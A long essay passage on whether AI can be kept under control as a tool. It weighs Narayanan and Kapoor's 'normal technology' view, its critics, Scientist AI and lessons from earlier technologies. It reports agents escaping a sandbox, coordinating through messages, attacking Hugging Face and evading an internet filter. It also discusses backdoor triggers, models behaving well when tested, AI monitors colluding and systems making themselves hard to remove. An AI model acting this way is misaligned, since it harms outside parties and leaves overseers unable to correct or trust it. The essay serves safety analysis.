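where *s* is the saving, *p* is the chance of an accident that the approvals would have prevented, *L* is the damage it would do, and *λ* is the share of the damage that the employer has to pay for. If one job in a thousand would do £200,000 of damage, the expected damage is £200 a job. An employer who has to pay for all of it keeps the approvals. One who pays for only a quarter, because the rest falls on strangers, expects to lose £50 and drops them.

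Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought developers could get the benefits of advanced AI without building a general agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each doing one limited task with a fixed amount of time and computing power. One service might design a circuit and another might check it. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, including research on better AI, but no service would need long-term aims.

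Early chatbots fitted Drexler's description quite well, but within a few years developers were running the same kind of model in loops, as Branwen had predicted. Dividing work into limited tasks restricts what AI can do only if the tasks stay separate. In OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026, the tasks were separate and limited, but the agents connected them by leaving one another messages.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

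In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case that people can keep control of AI. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that it will probably remain one for the foreseeable future, and that people should treat it as one. They also apply the term to major technologies such as electricity and the internet.

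Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate has focused too much on intelligence, when the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but better technology and knowledge let them alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. But they think a capable system can do catastrophic harm only if it also acquires power, and that people can prevent this. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that people can, so they try to ensure that a powerful system would not have harmful goals.

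Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring a person to approve every action would slow the work so much that the person would start agreeing to everything or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and monitoring software can alert a person when the system does something unusual. A fail-safe returns the system to a safe state when something breaks. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires, so an agent that books trains might have a payment card with a £100 limit and no access to its user's email. Designers can also make actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for a month. They predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, just as many factory workers now look after machines.

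Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it robbed a shop to get them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. They concede that social media turned out differently, partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car.

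A system that behaved well only until people trusted it would pass such tests. The essay calls this an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to detect deception, and the defences that protect banks and power grids from criminals would also protect them from a misaligned agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero and that research could find out. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course to hit. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count nuclear war as speculative, because more observation would do little to settle whether it will happen.

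### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. Its later reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, says the main disagreement is over whether this will happen. The group expects it to begin within two to ten years. If it does, arguments about what people can control today will soon be out of date.

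The two sides disagree first about how quickly people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor found that hospitals, courts and insurers still mostly used decades-old statistics to predict what individuals would do. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users matter more than the most cautious institutions, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals arranging it. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion is using it as a tool, however, so the study is better evidence of how fast people take AI's advice than of how fast they let it act on its own. The AI Futures Project also expects the most important users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and points out that Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis. The omission is serious.

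Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI will learn slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, as self-driving cars did over two decades. The reply is that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because AI needed far more data than people do, and later systems may need less.

The AI Futures Project mocks the claim that intelligence is too vague to reason with. By the same logic, it says, no machine can be larger than a human, since size could mean height, weight or volume. It may be impossible to say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. The group also sees no reason to think the best human forecasters or persuaders are close to the limit of what is possible.

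The group agrees that audits, monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, because they give people more time. It doubts they would be enough later. It says a good password stops most thieves but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal. Using AI to watch AI has a similar weakness, because if both systems are misaligned they may cooperate. The agents in OpenAI's test, which the company had meant to keep apart, give this objection some support.

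The reply also rejects the category of speculative risk, because estimates of the chance of nuclear war are similarly uncertain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. In early March 2020 some people dismissed the danger of a Covid pandemic because predictions of one rested on unproven assumptions. Not knowing whether a risk is zero is a poor reason to treat it as zero. This objection works better against the label "speculative" than against Narayanan and Kapoor's policy, because they do want governments to prepare by strengthening defences that would help against both misaligned agents and criminals.

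Finally, the group thinks preparation should start now even if the danger is decades away, citing antibiotic resistance as a problem that earlier generations could have eased. But the two sides agree on much, including whistleblower protections and incident reporting rules, and the AI Futures Project calls its opponents "maybe 75% allies".

### How the predictions have fared

*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. This prediction has held so far. The Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had overtaken the typical member of the public but were about 20 per cent behind superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. If the trend stays linear, the models will match superforecasters around mid-2027.

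The essay made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. A controlled experiment published in 2025 found that GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the other person, was more persuasive than a human in most one-to-one debates. But people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that such tests don't show whether AI can talk people into doing something dangerous. The result makes it harder to believe that humans are already nearly as persuasive as possible, though it doesn't strictly refute the prediction.

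The prediction that people would be slow to adopt AI for important tasks has done better. In the July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan reported that agents' accuracy had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70 per cent might always succeed on the same seven tasks out of ten, so people can safely give it those. Or it might have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, so it will get a given task right three times running only about 34 per cent of the time. Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently have any two, but not all three, of these properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without people.

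The claim that organisations extend trust only after proven reliability looks weaker, because OpenAI knew most about its agents and still didn't control them well. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former OpenAI safety worker says the company failed to respond adequately to three alarms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes earlier warnings. In April and June 2025, the institute rehearsed a loss of control at an AI company and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

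Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the incidents in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology. Security specialists had mostly blamed carelessness, and AI safety researchers had mostly blamed misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think both groups are partly right. They write that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs research, better tools and changes in how companies work.

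They say new evidence has changed their views on safety, although they remain cautiously optimistic. In 2025 they expected market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they are run. They had always allowed for regulation, but they now give it a larger role, which suggests they no longer expect companies to choose adequate control without outside pressure.

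### AI designed not to act

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wants developers to build AI systems that have no goals. MIT Technology Review's *Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?* (2025) quotes his view that building ever more capable agents is "playing Russian roulette with humanity". In February 2025, he and his colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI. One part of it would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. It would try to explain why people wrote what they did, rather than learn to imitate their writing as a language model does.

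Such a system could act as a check on agents. Before an agent did anything, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm by considering every theory *T* that might be true:

*P*(harm) = Σ *P*(harm if *T* is true) × *P*(*T*)

Suppose an agent asks to run a clean-up script. There is a 90 per cent chance that the script deletes only temporary files, which would cause harm one time in a thousand, and a 10 per cent chance that it also deletes the backups, which would cause harm half the time. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the system blocks the script, even though the script probably deletes only temporary files.

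Bengio founded a nonprofit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Scientist AI faces a new form of Branwen's objection. Anyone could ask it which command is most likely to achieve some result, run that command, report what happened and ask again. A few lines of code would automate this and turn the system into an agent. Scientist AI could also check other agents, but those agents would still be operating and might find actions whose danger it underestimates.

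Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face proposed a simpler rule in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risk grows as people give up more control, so developers should stop short of full autonomy. At the bottom of their scale, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels the model chooses between branches of the program, then which tools to use, then whether to take another step. At the top it writes and runs its own code without limits set in advance. To show the value of human control, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people checked other sources before deciding whether to retaliate.

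The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because ordinary coding agents routinely write and run their own code. The limits around them keep them below the top level. One such limit is the sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer from which a program is not supposed to reach anything else. When OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, the same models moved up the scale, although no one had decided that they should.

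### What people delegated in 2026, and what they took back

Programmers have been among the quickest to delegate work to agents. But Narayanan said in the lecture that AI as Normal Technology published in July that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of their job before agents. People still decide what the software should do, test it and take responsibility for it when it fails. He added that many companies that had rushed to automate business processes with agents were discovering the limits and costs, including legal liability when an agent deleted important data. For now he expects agents that work alongside people to do much better than agents that replace them.

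The AI companies also want to delegate their own research. The former safety worker writing in DT Next says that both OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Narayanan points out that the phrase could mean that a model suggests small changes to its own design and a program automatically keeps the ones that work, or that AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. The second would delegate far more than the first. The AI Futures Project predicted that AI companies would be among the most important adopters, and few outside rules limit how they use their own models.

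After the summer's incidents, the companies took back some of this autonomy. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

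So developers can still withdraw autonomy, and did so even though it set them back somewhat. But each company decided when to stop and when to start again, and OpenAI had its new incident about three weeks after restarting its largest run. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour, announced a new system for disclosing such incidents, and warned that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer".

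Some people in the AI industry say they would prefer to go more slowly if everyone did. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* in May (Clark, 2026) that slowing down would probably be good, but that without a coordinated global slowdown development would continue at a breakneck pace. His own company is in that race. In July more than 1,300 people in the industry signed a letter calling for a way to manage the pace worldwide, according to DT Next. To slow down, they need a rule that also binds their competitors.

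### Who would have to act

Developers would have to restrict agents in tests as strictly as in products, and give someone the authority to stop a test when an alarm goes off. They would also have to improve these controls at least as fast as they improve the agents. If an agent became much more capable than the people and programs watching it, restricting its access might no longer work, and its developers would have to rely on it having the right goals.

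Businesses that use agents face similar decisions. The Cloud Security Alliance compares any organisation that gives agents passwords, tools and network access to the owner of a small chemical plant, whose accidents can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. An owner who is legally liable for the damage is more willing to keep expensive safeguards. Liability raises *λ* in the inequality for human approvals.

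Courts and investigators will influence how much of the damage companies pay for. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the attack on Hugging Face. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that an investigation of the models' behaviour could help OpenAI defend itself by drawing attention away from how managers designed the test. If a company can avoid liability by calling its agent rogue, *λ* falls, and other companies have less reason to keep their agents under control. A developer can be negligent even if its agent has unwanted goals.

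No single company can keep AI as a tool on its own, so governments would have to act. David Hoffman, a Duke University professor whose argument Cahoon and Sparacino summarise, thinks voluntary rules have failed and wants outside oversight of tests on the most advanced models. Countries would also need an agreement with each other if national rules just moved the riskiest work abroad.

Restrictions on a few large companies would not cover everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that models anyone can download are only a few months behind the best ones. They argue that to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would need to license models and restrict what researchers may publish, and that even then one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the effort. They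 would rather see governments pay for better defences, but admit that this requires Congress and many agencies to work together, which those bodies have not been good at. Schneier goes further in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* and calls attempts at control futile.

That is too strong a description of the big developers, who did pull their agents back in August and September, but it is closer to the truth for everyone else. In 2023 an anonymous programmer connected a language model to the internet, named it ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter. The programmer had deliberately given up every kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and other people were safe because the model could not do what it had been told to do.

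## Which lessons from earlier technologies still hold

Nobody has long experience of controlling AI agents, so the people who have to do it borrow lessons from earlier technologies such as boilers, drugs, reactors and computer worms. According to Premise 3 of the argument that AI is different, those lessons apply only to instruments. If so, people would have to discard nearly all of them once an AI system had goals of its own. Whether that follows depends on what makes a lesson carry over from one case to another, which philosophers of science have studied as analogical reasoning.

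### Ginger beer, lifts and cranes

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why such an argument can't be judged by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences. Many similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion, and some count against it. For example, microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which is a reason to look for them on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But it was more likely to support life then, because cold makes life harder.

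Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, in 1966 distinguished similarities between two cases from causes within each. Reid had plenty of similarities but no evidence that having a moon helps a planet support life. Hesse required such a causal link, and also that the new case lack nothing essential to the old one. But what counts as essential depends on what someone is trying to infer. Paul Bartha, a Canadian philosopher, therefore proposed in 2010 to first state exactly what produces the result in the known case, then check whether the new case lacks anything this causal link depends on, and disregard any other differences.

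Courts reason in much the same way. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a ginger-beer maker owed a duty of care to a woman who fell ill after finding a dead snail in her bottle, partly because she had no chance to examine the contents before she drank them. A later court applied the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift fall. Another court refused to apply it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine it and knew about the defects. The principle required that the victim couldn't check for the defect, so it covered the bottle and the lift but not the crane, even though a lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer.

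On this view, an AI system's goals invalidate a lesson from earlier technologies only if the lesson depended on the hazard having no goals. A lesson may also fail because of other differences. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex plants, whereas anyone can cheaply copy a model once its developer has released the parameters. Controls that rely on guarding scarce material therefore transfer badly to released models, even if the AI has no goals. Nuclear history can still provide warnings about failed policies and make radical proposals easier to consider, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on that history.

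*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post by oliviahelens, argues instead that electricity is the wrong "reference class" for AI, because earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, while AI can act on the world "with its mind". That may be true, but Bartha's test doesn't require AI to belong to a single class. AI can resemble electricity in how slowly hospitals adopt it and still resemble a human intruder in how it tries to get past security measures.

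### Eight cases and four properties

The cases in this history differ in which kinds of agency they had:

| | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Replication | Strategic adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's governor | Yes | Only as error correction | No | No |
| Landmine | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leaded petrol | No | No | No | No |
| Slammer worm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Resistant bacteria | Yes | Slight: some swim towards food | Yes | No, they adapt blindly |
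| East India Company | No, people decided | Yes, through people | No | Yes, through people |
| Market | Partly: nobody decides the total | No | No | Only by the people in it |
| AI agent in 2026 | Yes | Yes, within a task | In tests, when told to | Sometimes |

Some of these entries depend on who is judging. Parliament, for example, might have given the East India Company a "yes" for autonomy, since the company fought several wars without asking its permission.

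The landmine is a precedent for autonomy alone, and the Slammer worm is a precedent for autonomy combined with replication. Bacteria have both and also adapt, though without foresight. The East India Company had goals and strategy, but people supplied them. AlphaZero had autonomy, a goal and a strategy, but only within board games. No artefact before the AI agents of the 2020s combined those three properties and used them on the people around it. An artefact that also copied itself outside a test, without anyone telling it to, would have no precedent. Humans have autonomy, goals, strategy and replication, but their children take about twenty years to reach adulthood and often disagree with them.

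### Faults show themselves in use

Engineers seldom get a new machine right the first time. They sell it, something breaks, and they find out why and build a better one. For this to work, the fault must cause visible trouble while the damage is still small, and it must do so under the conditions in which people happen to be looking. If a fault appears at random once in a thousand uses, the chance that it stays hidden through *n* uses is

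(1 − 1/1,000)^*n*

which falls to about 0.7 per cent after 5,000 uses. A fault that appears only in conditions nobody has met yet will stay hidden however long people wait.

Technologies without agency can have hidden faults too. CFCs were used in refrigerators for more than forty years before anyone noticed that they damage the ozone layer. Strategic adaptation can make faults harder to find, because a system that can tell when people are checking can behave well at those times. Volkswagen's cars did this because people had programmed them to. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which a model misbehaved only if its prompt contained a particular trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The behaviour could survive even if the model had no goal, because the training never included the trigger.

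The lesson still holds to a degree for the agents of 2026, because they are bad at hiding things. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. A developer that has found a fault and a fix can also update every copy it runs at once, whereas a car maker has to write to owners and hope they bring their cars in. But as models get better at recognising tests, a year without incidents becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

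### Regulating users regulates the harm

Cars and pesticides do nothing until somebody uses them, so governments license drivers and tell farmers what they may spray. Regulating users works when their decisions determine whether harm occurs and rules can be enforced against them. This approach fits an AI agent less well. If a customer asks for a train ticket and the agent hacks the railway to get one, punishing the customer will do little to prevent the next case. But rules can also apply to the people who trained the agent and chose to sell it. Donoghue v Stevenson, the 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, put a duty on the manufacturer because it could keep snails out of the bottles, and the same reasoning works for an AI developer.

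The law has also long dealt with property that has goals. In English law, anyone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the damage it does, however careful they were. The rule works even though nobody chose the tiger's goals, because a keeper can buy a stronger cage or decide not to keep a tiger.

Liability would be harder to apply to an AI agent that no one controlled. If copies of a model ran on hijacked machines, the machines' owners wouldn't know about them, and fining those owners would achieve little. Replication would cause this difficulty, and the agent's goals would add to it only if they led the agent to escape or resist removal. The Conficker worm, for example, had no goals but persisted after its makers lost interest in it.

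### Harm spreads no faster than adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for AI as a normal technology relies heavily on how long people take to adopt new tools. In a passage that oliviahelens quotes, they note that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The blogger replies that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. Both can be right, but safety depends on whether harm rises with the number of users, as it did with leaded petrol. If one car in a hundred burned it, the air held about a hundredth as much lead as if every car had.

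The Slammer worm of 2003 was an exception to the rule that a technology spreads only as fast as people adopt it. Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected computers doubled in seconds, though nobody had adopted the worm. It could infect only computers running certain database software, which people had spent years installing, so adoption of that software still limited how far the worm could spread.

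Harm can also reach people who haven't adopted the system that causes it. Agents that another company was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hadn't installed them. People took years to make chatbots part of their working day, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight for all its users, most of whom will notice only that the answers have changed.

The lesson is therefore still a reasonable guide to how soon AI will change accountancy or teaching, because those changes require millions of people to work differently, but it works poorly for break-ins or anything else that a single careless operator can cause.

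### Layered safeguards multiply

Safety engineers compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. As with the three safeguards at the chemical plant, the layers' failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. In the extreme case that Dung and Mai describe, ten layers that always fail together protect no better than one.

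Dung and Mai then examined seven methods of making AI safe and seven conditions under which they might fail. The methods include training on human ratings, having two models debate in front of a human judge, and the Scientist AI that Bengio proposed. They tentatively concluded that many of the methods share weaknesses. One is that developers may skip any method that makes their product noticeably worse. Another is that several methods might fail if AI abilities jump suddenly.

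Neither weakness depends on the AI having goals. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators. But an AI agent, unlike a tsunami, may search for a weakness that all the safeguards share.

In both cases, the remedy is to choose safeguards that fail for different reasons. Suppose a training method fails in 10 per cent of dangerous situations. A second training method might fail in half of those, leaving 5 per cent uncovered. A crude limit on what the system can spend or delete might fail in 20 per cent of all dangerous situations, but for unrelated reasons, so adding it instead would leave only 2 per cent uncovered. The limit is the better addition even though it is less reliable on its own, as long as the system can't learn to get around it. Dung and Mai excluded monitoring and outside controls from their analysis, but they expect these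 to be valuable because they work so differently from training.

### Entrenched technologies are hard to withdraw

One discouraging lesson is that a technology is hard to withdraw once people rely on it, whether or not the hazard it poses is passive. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, dates from 1989, and its designers assumed that everyone using it could be trusted. A single wrong setting can cut off a whole country. Engineers have added partial fixes ever since, because nobody can switch off the internet to install something better.

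This is already beginning to happen with AI. When OpenAI tried to replace its GPT-4o model, users who had grown attached to it, or had built their work around it, protested until the company brought it back. GPT-4o didn't need to plan anything for this to happen. A system that did plan could deliberately make itself hard to remove, for example by taking over the tasks its overseers found most tedious. People would also lower their expectations to fit what it did well, a process Winner called reverse adaptation.

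An AI model can be easier to withdraw than an earlier technology. Ending leaded petrol meant changing refineries, pumps and engines all over the world. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it in a minute, provided it can tolerate the complaints. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping other ways of building AI in reserve, so that developers can switch if the current kind starts to seriously resist shutdown.

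Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule. Having goals does little by itself to weaken any of these lessons. Strategic adaptation weakens the lessons about visible faults and layered safeguards, and replication weakens the lessons about users and adoption. Computer worms showed the effect of replication long before language models were connected to a command line. If a system could both adapt strategically and replicate, the old lessons would lose most of their power to reassure, but the warning about entrenchment would still apply.

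### When agency makes things safer

Lessons from earlier tools can be too pessimistic about AI as well as too optimistic, because a tool serves whoever holds it and does not report its own faults. A white cane goes wherever its owner points it, but trainers teach guide dogs to disobey the command "forward" when a car is coming. An AI agent that shared human aims could similarly refuse to help a poisoner, and it could report a fault in itself before anyone noticed.

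In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI agents whose goals are stored in ordinary, readable language are safer than what came before. Such an agent behaves as if it had beliefs and desires, so people can predict it much as they predict one another. If it keeps buying first-class tickets, its owner can read its goals and check whether someone wrote "comfortable" instead of "cheap" by mistake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought these agents should cut estimates of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe, given human-level AI, to about a tenth.

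That now looks too generous. Investigators could later work out from readable text why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody could have done from parameters alone. But the agents attacked even though their written instructions ruled it out, so something besides their written goals was also influencing their behavior. A comment on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay had raised a related worry about how to protect the underlying model from attack, and had also asked whether such agents would be too slow to compete.

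The philosopher Inchul Yum argues that solving the alignment problem may do more harm than good, because if agents are easy to align, criminals can align them too. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that the comparison has to be with a world in which AI improves anyway. Better surveillance will arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment, so it shouldn't count against alignment. Yum also leaves a misalignment catastrophe off his list of bad outcomes, and his examples of misalignment are mild, such as software that garbles a name. A method that raised the risk of catastrophic misuse from 2 to 3 per cent but lowered the risk of catastrophic misalignment from 5 to 1 per cent would still be well worth having.

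Yum's argument is strongest against agents that are loyal to whoever is using them, which makes them very good tools. An agent like the guide dog avoids his problem because its user can't switch off its standards. But an agent that holds to its standards against its user's wishes will also do so when those standards are wrong. Developers who want the protection therefore have to keep the power to correct the agent, which means the agent can't protect anyone from them. The record so far is modestly encouraging. One agent at OpenAI refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious, although about 700 took part.

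### Putting the two records together

Someone who is unsure whether AI will remain an instrument can estimate the risk in each case and weight the answers. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that AI behaves as an instrument, with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a 30 per cent chance that it doesn't, with a 20 per cent risk. The total is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 0.7% + 6% = 6.7%

The history of technology informs only 0.7 percentage points of the 6.7 per cent estimate, the part that comes from the case in which AI is an instrument. About nine tenths of the estimate comes from the case in which AI is something else, where that history is least informative, so more research on earlier technologies won't change the estimate much. Halving the risk from instruments lowers the total only to 6.35 per cent, whereas halving the chance that AI is something else lowers it to 3.85 per cent. Replacing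 the 1 per cent risk from instruments with the 3 per cent that Laplace's rule gave for thirty harmless technologies raises the total to 8.1 per cent.

With the risk from an instrument held at 1 per cent, other assumptions give these totals:

| Chance that AI is not an instrument | If the risk is then 5% | If it is then 20% | If it is then 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 15.7% |
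| 50% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 25.5% |

The method is a version of one that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied to fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. They start from the fact that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound,

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* if *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* if not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

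A report might put the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is wrong, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, the real risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. An error rate of one in a thousand is plausible. By one statistical estimate, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every medical journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do.

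One objection is that a flawed argument might have overstated the risk rather than understated it. Ord and colleagues reply that when the published figure is close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower. The objection has more force with AI, because the starting figure is 1 per cent and some AI systems that aren't instruments may share human aims. Suppose that, of the 30 percentage points assigned to AI not being an instrument, 20 belong to agents that share human aims, with a risk of 0.5 per cent, and 10 to agents that don't, with a risk of 30 per cent. With the remaining 70 points at 1 per cent, the total risk falls to 0.7 + 0.1 + 3, or 3.8 per cent.

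None of these numbers comes from measurement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough figures by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and waiting for reliable probabilities is itself a decision. That justifies making an estimate, but not one as precise as 6.7 per cent. The calculation is useful mainly because people can see from it which number they disagree about.

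### Precedents for the unprecedented

The 20 per cent also needs evidence, and James Miller, an economist at Smith College, has looked for some outside the history of technology. His essay "Precedents for the Unprecedented" lists thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong and matches each with similar cases that have already happened. They range from Cortés in Mexico to cuckoos, whose eggs have evolved to resemble those of the birds they exploit.

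His example of hired soldiers is the best one, because the mechanism is clear. A ruler who depends on a force stronger than his own guards keeps his throne only as long as that force wants him there. Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax in 193 and auctioned the throne. The Ottoman sultans tried much harder to guarantee loyalty. They took Christian boys from their families and raised them in barracks as Janissaries, who were legally the sultan's slaves and had no outside ties. The Janissaries became loyal to one another instead, and later killed a sultan who wanted to reform them. A plan to have copies of one AI model supervise each other could fail in the same way, if the copies protect one another.

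But Miller collects only disasters, so the list can't show how often hired soldiers overthrow the rulers who employ them. The Swiss Guard, for example, has protected popes since 1506, and most of its men in Rome died in 1527 defending one of them against an army that had mutinied over its pay. To estimate the risk, someone would have to list every ruler who hired soldiers he couldn't have beaten and count how many lost power to them. If 20 out of 200 did, the rate would be 10 per cent, and readers could dispute that figure. Miller wrote the essay with extensive help from an AI system, and now that anyone can produce long lists of parallels so easily, the length of a list is no evidence for its conclusion.

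Many of his cases also assume what is in dispute. Cortés landed in Mexico with ambitions of his own, but premise 2 raises the question of whether AI will have any. The conquests are evidence about how bad things would be if it did, but not about how likely that is. Even then, they are an imperfect analogy for superintelligence, because the Spaniards who took Peru were no cleverer than the Incas. They had steel, horses and a civil war to exploit, and disease had arrived before them. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power matters more than intelligence at least as well as it supports Miller's.

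In 1802 Napoleon sent Polish troops to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, telling them they would be fighting criminals. When they found they were there to restore slavery, some deserted and some joined the rebels. Miller rightly counts this as hired force turning on its employer, but it also shows a benefit of agency, because the soldiers, unlike their muskets, could refuse to fight for slavery.

Miller's approach does expose a gap in premise 3. People were controlling soldiers, stewards and officials who had plans of their own long before they had steam engines. Roman emperors kept the legions out of Italy for about two centuries, and the Praetorians were dangerous partly because they were exempt from this rule. Restricting an AI agent's access follows the same principle, but the principle carries over imperfectly. A legion on the Rhine needed weeks to reach Rome and would be seen coming, while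 an AI agent with a stolen password can get into a system immediately.
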